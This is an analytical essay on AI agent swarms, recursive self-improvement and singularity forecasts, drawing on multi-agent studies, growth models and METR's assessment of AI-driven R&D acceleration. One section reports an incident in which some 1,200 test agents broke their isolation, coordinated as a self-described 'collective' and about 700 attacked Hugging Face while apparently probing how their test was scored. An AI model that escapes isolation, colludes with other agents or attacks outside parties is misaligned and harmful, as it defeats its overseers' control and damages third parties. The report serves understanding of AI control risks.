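A dynamical node both sends information to the system and receives feedback from it. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is a node because the app records what holds their attention and changes what it displays next, but a camera that only films a beach isn't, because it receives no feedback. Brain implants would tighten the connection, but Schneider's argument doesn't depend on them.

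She considers the first and third premises true already. The first is easier to satisfy because she counts "savant" systems as hyperintelligent. These are AIs with a broad range of abilities that far exceed ours in some respects and fall short in others, such as a language model that can write ten pages in seconds but invents some of the facts in them. She is unsure whether the second premise is true yet, partly because governments might be running large systems in secret, but when she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected it to be true within five to ten years if trends continued.

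Schneider thinks there could be several global brains, perhaps each belonging to a company such as Alphabet. She doesn't claim that the whole internet would form one, or that a global brain would be conscious. Her definition doesn't require people and machines together to do better than the machines alone. Feedback between the parts of a system isn't enough to make it intelligent. A driver in a traffic jam responds to the cars around him and adds to the jam, but the jam isn't intelligent. Schneider makes a good case that people and AI services now influence each other constantly, but she doesn't establish that the combination is a superhuman thinker.

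This objection does not resolve Schneider's worry about control. Each company tests its own AI services, but no one tests what happens when thousands of competing services interact. Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem, and compares testing services separately to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. She adds that even experts may be unable to tell where such a system begins and ends, since one app can belong to several overlapping networks.

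A network can get out of control long before it becomes a superhuman mind. This happened on a small scale in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its own at 0.998 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Nobody had designed that outcome, and neither program was intelligent.

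### When a team of AI agents beats a single agent

AI agents are much easier to study than human societies, because researchers can run the same agent alone and in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and their results were joined at the end. Other teams had a manager, debated as equals, or did both. The later version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, organisation and task set. A team could use about as much computation in total as a single agent, so each member could do less.

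| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% |

The changes are relative, so the gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 35% to 63%. A manager could have one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third study operations. Teams did badly at planning in Minecraft, a building game, because the work didn't divide usefully. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks in place and craft the wall. Teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the supplies, though any one agent could have done both immediately, and they used up their budget on messages.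 The worst kind of team succeeded only 17% of the time.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. Their formula picked the best way to organise agents in 87% of cases not used to fit it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, too few for a 2% difference to be meaningful.

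The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* covers an earlier version of this study, with 180 runs, and reports that errors compound up to 17 times faster in a team without communication. But the later version explains that this number estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed at their tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

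Researchers at Stanford reached a similar conclusion for reasoning problems that need only text. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team with the same computing budget, because every handoff can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted much of the input, since splitting up the text made the noise easier to filter out.

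Too many members can also stop a group from agreeing. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard gave each AI agent a view of part of a national flag and let the agents discuss which country it belonged to. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best size of 16 applies only to this game. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams that mixed models did better than teams built from one, as Condorcet's reasoning would suggest.

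These results count against the idea that connecting enough agents will automatically produce a superior mind. Tech Jacks Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* reports that in the Superminds Test, a society of some two million agents failed to outperform one leading model on complex reasoning. If it describes the test correctly, that result also counts against the idea.

However, the experiments have important limits. Kim and colleagues kept the budget fixed, whereas a company that runs a swarm adds computing power with every agent. Their teams also had at most four members, and the models mostly had to rely on instructions to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) correctly predicted that this would change. OpenAI's Noam Brown has since said that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them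 tools to message each other. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expected people to design teams of agents much as they design companies. He writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong, because organising work turned out to be "just one more thing AI can learn to do". *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives a reason to expect more progress. Copies of one model share the same internal settings, so any copy should understand what another writes. A commenter replied that even one person can fail to understand his own writing, since some mornings he can't understand the code he wrote the night before.

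### How much does a swarm add?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam accepts that large swarms of agents are useful but argues that they mostly add speed. Many agents can get through a long list of problems quickly, but he finds that the gains from adding more agents to a single hard problem shrink fast and may stop.

Naam distinguishes several rates at which the gains from adding agents can shrink. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, such as five points on a test. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse for hard problems, though he says there is less data than he would like. If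 he is right, a billion copies of today's models could do a huge amount of work but would not be able to solve much harder problems.

Some evidence supports him. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, results improved most between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

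A September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley supports the other side. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team finished. The result currently rests on a handful of tasks, but if it holds up more widely, a swarm can do things that its members can't do alone.

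Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed a measure from economists who study human teams. It treats N agents as getting as much done as N^λ perfectly coordinated agents would, so a λ of 1 means no effort is wasted. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people. With λ at 0.6, a swarm of 100 does the work of about 16 perfectly coordinated agents, and a swarm of 10,000 does the work of about 250. Ord is estimating how much sooner a swarm finishes, while Naam's main claim is about how hard a problem it can solve, so the two don't conflict. Better training could also raise λ. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know how quickly our ability to use many researchers at once will improve, not only how many there will be.

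The type of problem also matters. Understanding AI reports that the Microsoft and Berkeley teams helped most on long tasks where someone can check progress along the way. Models Do Things' *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* makes the same point about programming, where agents can succeed with strange code if it passes the tests. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* finds that current models can solve open mathematical problems but often have worse judgement than an intern. A swarm gains little from producing a thousand candidate answers if it can't tell which is right.

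A large difference in speed is also hard to distinguish from a difference in ability. A problem that would take one agent 80 years is out of reach for most purposes, so a swarm that solves it in a month has made it solvable. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure the limits of swarms matter much while individual models keep improving so quickly.

### Ten thousand mathematicians

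In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours.

Naam and Understanding AI both treat the problem as solved, but the announcement is too recent for the result to have met the prize's conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the money, requires that two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the result. Until specialists accept the proof, it is safer to call it a claimed solution.

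Even if the proof is correct, it wouldn't show how much the swarm contributed. Brown said he would give less than 10% of the credit to working in a group, and he credited the strength of the new model instead. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried the comparison because thousands of agents are so expensive to run.

If Ord's estimate applied to this newer model, the swarm would have worked between 100 and 630 times as fast as a single agent. One agent working without a break would then have taken roughly one to six years, if it could have kept track of its work for that long, which a single agent may not be able to do. The result is therefore strong evidence that a swarm can speed up hard intellectual work, but weak evidence that it can think thoughts its members can't.

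### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be alone

The clearest case of agents working together without a plan came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Understanding AI reports that the agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm".

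The agents did more than share a message board. They pooled information and spent several days pursuing a goal their developers had not set. But about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join in, which would be odd for a single mind. Nobody has reported what the best single agent could have done in the same conditions. The agents' use of the word "collective" is poor evidence too, because a model can learn the language of swarms from stories in its training data.

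The incident supports part of Schneider's worry. The group behaved in a way that no one had designed, and tests of one agent at a time might well have missed it. But she was concerned about services from competing companies, whereas all these agents came from one developer, which had trained some of its models to cooperate. Brown had found cooperation very hard to train. It is still unknown whether rival companies' agents would cooperate so readily.

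The agents also failed to correct their most serious mistake, when hundreds of them went along with an attack that none should have made. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, and a group made mostly of copies has few members likely to see things differently.

### Would it be "god-like"?

An intelligence might seem god-like because it has no limits, or because it is so much more powerful than everyone else that resistance is pointless. The physical and mathematical limits on intelligence rule out the first kind, but it is less obvious whether they also rule out the second.

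This came up in autumn 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate AI. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter instead. In the letter, as Alexander quotes it, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an omniscient machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and its knowledge of the world is "attainable only by observation and experimentation".

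Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will eventually pass humans. He wrote that people can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test.

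He is right that a vague word can still have clear cases. But the fact that many abilities rise together doesn't show how far they can rise, or whether more intelligence can replace missing facts. It also doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, on a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, but that number has no meaning on any existing scale.

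Pinker's point about experiments applies to any intelligence. Thinking alone can't show whether a new drug causes liver damage after two years of use if the existing evidence doesn't settle it. Someone has to measure the effects, and that takes time. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and learn more from each one. A network could run thousands at once, but it would still have to wait for the slowest ones to finish.

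Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because a million is roughly 20 doublings. Real weather is even harder to forecast, since errors at small scales grow faster. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can't be forecast much beyond two weeks, even with nearly perfect instruments. Heylighen's modest version of omniscience, knowing whatever we need to solve our problems, would fail if we needed to know next year's storms. However, controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed nudges can keep some chaotic systems in a chosen pattern.

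Other problems would take too long to solve by brute force. A salesman who has to visit 60 cities and return home can choose among about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer will ever check them one by one. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 stops and proved it was the shortest, using the problem's structure to rule out almost all the alternatives. A hard limit on the worst cases of a problem can still allow computers to solve many of the cases people care about.

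The AI researcher François Chollet appealed to a more general limit, the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the real world has regularities and is not a random sample of possible worlds. This is why human brains outperform those of other primates on a huge variety of tasks, and even work on the Moon.

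These limits would apply to a superintelligence's rivals too, and its power would depend on how it compared with them. No computer knows the right move in every chess position, but the best programs beat every human. Even so, a program that started without its queen and both rooks would lose to a grandmaster. Likewise, a superhuman mind could do very little without access to laboratories, factories or money. If it ran a large part of the economy, it might be impossible to resist even if it were far from omniscient.

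Pinker thinks the extreme scenarios also rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of his letter. Intelligence doesn't imply such a desire, but a system can do harm without it. METR concluded that the agents that attacked a real company in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Pinker counts cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents among the dangers he takes seriously.

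## Does accelerating progress lead to a singularity?

How far a machine could pull ahead of its rivals depends partly on how fast it improves. People who expect a singularity usually think improvement will accelerate because each advance makes the next one easier. Some kinds of feedback keep accelerating and others fade, so the argument depends first on the mathematics of the feedback and then on measuring it. In 2026 outside researchers took some of these measurements inside a leading AI company.

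### Two feedback loops

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay. He argued that people use the tools of one stage of technology to build the tools of the next. For example, engineers drew the first computer chips by hand, but now they design new chips on computers that run on earlier chips. Better tools also earn more money, which pays for more research. This raises the growth rate itself, so Kurzweil expects growth to be faster than exponential.

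He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. But nobody knows what a year of progress is, because no unit covers chips, vaccines and railways together. Researchers can therefore test the law on particular quantities, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of computing, but not on technology as a whole.

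The British mathematician I. J. Good described a different loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence and disagrees with it. There may be no explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the machines run short of something other than intelligence.

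Good's argument also requires programs that get better at improving themselves. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguishes these from programs that merely improve. A chess program that learns from its own games becomes stronger at chess but no better at writing chess programs.

Kurzweil's feedback loop involves people and, if he is right, has been running for centuries, whereas Good's starts only when machines can outdo their designers. Steady progress in computing is therefore good evidence for the first half of Kurzweil's account but little evidence for or against Good's.

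### When does a curve reach infinity?

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and is growing at 10% a year. If its growth is always proportional to its present level, then

dx/dt = 0.1x,

where t is the time in years and dx/dt is how fast x is growing. The solution is x = e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718. After ten years x has reached about 2.7. It goes on growing for ever and is never infinite.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the level:

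dx/dt = 0.1x².

The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). After ten years the bottom of the fraction is zero, so x is infinite.

| Year | Growth proportional to the level | Growth proportional to the level squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

An exponential curve always takes the same time to double, here about seven years. The squared curve takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. However many of these intervals you add, the total never reaches ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade. No real quantity can do this, so an equation that predicts infinity on a certain date must fail before that date. The practical question is how much growth happens before it fails.

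If growth is proportional to x^(1+k), x reaches infinity after 1/(0.1k) years for any k above zero, so the exponent doesn't have to be two. With k at 1 this takes ten years, and with k at 0.1 it takes a hundred. But after the first ten years, the curve with k at 0.1 has reached 2.87, only about 5% above the exponential. Ten years of data with ordinary noise would probably not distinguish this curve from the exponential, which never reaches infinity.

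If k is negative, the percentage growth rate falls over time. With k at −0.5, x reaches 2.25 after ten years and 36 after a hundred, when the exponential is above 22,000.

In Kurzweil's version, the growth rate rises with time. If the rate starts at 10% and grows by 10% a year, x reaches about 190 million after 30 years, compared with 20 if the rate stays at 10%. But x is still finite on every date, including 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

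### The Friday when population was to become infinite

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a curve for world population that reaches infinity at a finite date. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and grow faster.

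The team gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is what happens when growth is proportional to population raised to the power 2.01, which is almost exactly the squared case. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November.

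The curve typically differed from the historical estimates by only about 7%. The team calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own uncertainty at plus or minus five and a half years. According to TIME, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite, but used the equation to draw attention to his call for people to limit population growth.

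For more than thirty years his curve looked too cautious. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby told readers of *Science* in 1987 that the population was still ahead of schedule, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994. Then the two parted quickly:

| Year | The 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
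| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The population fell below the curve around 1994, but its growth rate had fallen short much earlier. The rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when the curve required only about 1.6%. By 1980 the curve required 2.1% and the real rate was about 1.8%. The population had built up a large lead by then, so it stayed above the curve for another fifteen years or so, and in 1990 the totals alone would still have made the forecast look good.

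*End of the world in 2026?* compares the curve with later data and attributes its failure to the lack of any limit on resources. But growth slowed because birth rates fell, not because people went hungry. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today, and birth rates fell furthest in countries that were becoming richer and better fed. More children survived, contraception became cheap, and more girls went to school. Some governments, above all China's, also pushed hard for smaller families. Von Foerster's team had proposed cutting the average family to just over two children, and the world has roughly reached that number, mostly without the control mechanism they had in mind.

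More people probably did produce more ideas, and the ideas produced more wealth, but the loop broke when the wealth stopped producing more people. The stated margin of five and a half years could not allow for this, because it covered only errors in fitting the curve and assumed that the curve had the right shape. The same equation also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, which suggests that the curve doesn't fit the distant past either.

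In an essay for the SSC Podcast (2019) that he labelled very speculative, Scott Alexander suggested that AI could repair the broken link. If machines could do research, wealth could buy more researchers regardless of how many children people had. This would make runaway growth possible again, but not certain, because the loop could still break somewhere else.

### Do growth curves always level off?

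The physicist Theodore Modis thinks every such curve levels off, as the population curve seems to be doing. In papers from the 2000s and 2010s, he argued that natural growth follows an S-shape, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing as it approaches a ceiling. He thought Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of an S for an exponential.

This mistake is easy to make. Suppose again that x starts at 1 and grows at 10% a year, but with a ceiling of 1,000, so that

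dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x/1000).

After 20 years, x is 7.3 and the exponential without a ceiling is 7.4. After 50 years they are 129 and 148, and after 100 years they are 957 and 22,000. For the first few decades, it is hard to tell from the data that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

Modis also fitted an S-curve to a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and concluded that change was already near its fastest. But the result depends heavily on which milestones are chosen. A list that counts the internet, the smartphone and the language model separately will show faster recent change than one that groups them as "computers". This weakness affects Modis's S-curve and Kurzweil's accelerating curve equally, because both used such lists.

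Kurzweil agrees that any single technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over, so the long curve of progress is made of many short S-curves stacked on top of each other. Inventors built calculating machines from gears, then electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits with many transistors on one chip. As each technology approached its limits, the price of computing kept falling because people were willing to pay for a replacement.

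That describes computing in the 20th century fairly well, but a replacement technology doesn't always arrive or catch on. Jet engines took over from propellers, and airliners were cruising at about 900 kilometres an hour by 1960. Supersonic flight was the obvious successor, and Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976. Airlines retired it in 2003, largely because it cost too much to run, and passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1960. Modis adds that a series of S-curves can together form a larger S-curve.

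Even if he is right that all growth must stop, AI may not level off until it is far beyond human intelligence. If it levelled off at a thousand times the ability of today's research laboratories, however anyone measured that, its growth would have followed an S-curve and still brought about a singularity in Vinge's loose sense.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers tried in 2010 to state the case for a singularity without relying on any growth curve. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His argument runs:

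1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Chalmers's dates are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades.

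He supports the first premise by arguing that if the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to get similar behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ought to manage it too. The second premise depends on engineers reaching AI by what he calls an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get something more intelligent. Training larger models has been extendible so far, whereas parents can't refine the process of having children to produce a genius. Perfectly copying one human brain might not be extendible either, unless engineers understood the copy well enough to change it.

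The third premise repeats Good's step. An AI+ is better than people at designing AI, so it can build something better than people could, and so on. For this to continue as far as AI++, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design. If each machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 50 generations the machines are 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains halve instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, each machine still builds a better one, but the machines never become more than about 21% better than the first.

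Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban, or a general loss of interest would be a defeater. Diminishing returns or a ceiling on intelligence would not, because these limit the ability itself, so he treats them as objections to his premises. If defeaters included everything that could prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be trivially true. He thought motivational obstacles were more likely than limits on capacity to prevent a singularity.

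### Better AI against harder ideas

Economists can restate the third premise in measurable terms. Research tends to become harder as a field advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether machines that improve themselves speed up progress more than this growing difficulty slows it.

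Cunningham and colleagues turn the contest into a formula. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If new methods cut the requirement to a third, efficiency has tripled. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing that experiments use. Progress in AI then speeds itself up, without any increase in outside inputs such as people and chips, if

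[λ / (1 − φ)] × e × c > 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort rises by 1%.
- φ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when the efficiency already achieved rises by 1%. When φ is below 1, a constant effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains, which is what economists mean by ideas getting harder to find. The formula assumes that φ is below 1.
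- e is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The product is the strength of the loop. A strength above 1 corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation, as in von Foerster's curve, but with better algorithms in place of people. If the strength stayed above 1 by a fixed margin, the equation would reach infinity at a finite date. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually dies down unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

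To estimate the strength, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so λ/(1 − φ) equals 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, so c is about 6.5 in their units. The loop then runs away if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

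The real figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). That puts the strength of the loop a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, so an average since 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

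The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, this lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Two of these researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

A loop can also speed up progress a great deal without running away. In this model, if training computing stays fixed and the other inputs grow steadily, a loop of constant strength L eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − L) times as fast as they would with no loop. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a strength of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The steady rate disappears only when the strength reaches 1, the threshold for a runaway loop.

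The strength can also change. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which stop when AI has improved the parts it is good at. Computing for experiments could also run short, because an AI that produces ten times as many ideas can't test them all on the same chips. By one estimate, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

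Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. Most of the easy improvements, the low apples, had already been made by then. Models have also improved since, and these six would have done better from a starting point with more improvements left to find.

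### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI already contributes to its research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared models' choices about what to try next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also points to CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, though the company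 used its own models to judge this.

None of these figures measures progress itself, meaning how quickly the resulting models improve. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without building models eight times as fast, and a lab that automates the easiest quarter of its research may gain little.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

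Training compute had been growing all along, but METR was confident that its growth had not sped up, so it could not explain the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors played a large part in late 2025. METR also found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident in its conclusions about them.

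METR's evidence about the loop is the best so far, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap. That is a reasonable motive, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

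The published estimate also depends on the analysis choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models can see a single jump at Mythos and little change otherwise. Including unreleased models makes a continuing acceleration much easier to see.

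The staff's own estimates are much higher. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If progress has only doubled, either these reports are inflated or something else is holding research back. Both are likely, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to finish.

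In Cunningham's calibration, progress passes the runaway threshold if a gain of less than about five points on the index doubles research effort. Doubling staff productivity would less than double research effort, because productivity is only one part of it. Still, if reports like these continued and proved accurate, the estimate of 9% per point would soon be out of date.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this acceleration, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

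Other evidence is less dramatic. Ramez Naam, writing in September before METR's report came out, asked where the intelligence explosion was, and judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models rises two to three times as fast. A single invention that moves the field to a steeper line would speed up progress without any runaway loop.

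The latest tests don't settle whether accelerating progress leads to a singularity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast in public models and becoming harder to measure.

Writers also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's note on the economics paper lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research done without people. By the loosest definition, it has been happening for years. Patel argued in 2025 that models would remain limited at most jobs until they could learn from experience as an employee does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might quickly become superb at tasks with answers a computer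 can check, including much of AI research, but improve far more slowly at everything else. Runaway improvement limited to checkable tasks would produce something well short of the god-like mind that some people expect.

A doubling at one company is consistent with either a feedback loop of moderate strength, which will settle at a faster pace, or the early part of a loop whose strength is about to pass 1. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see whether progress keeps speeding up when staff and computing stop growing, but AI companies have so far kept adding both.

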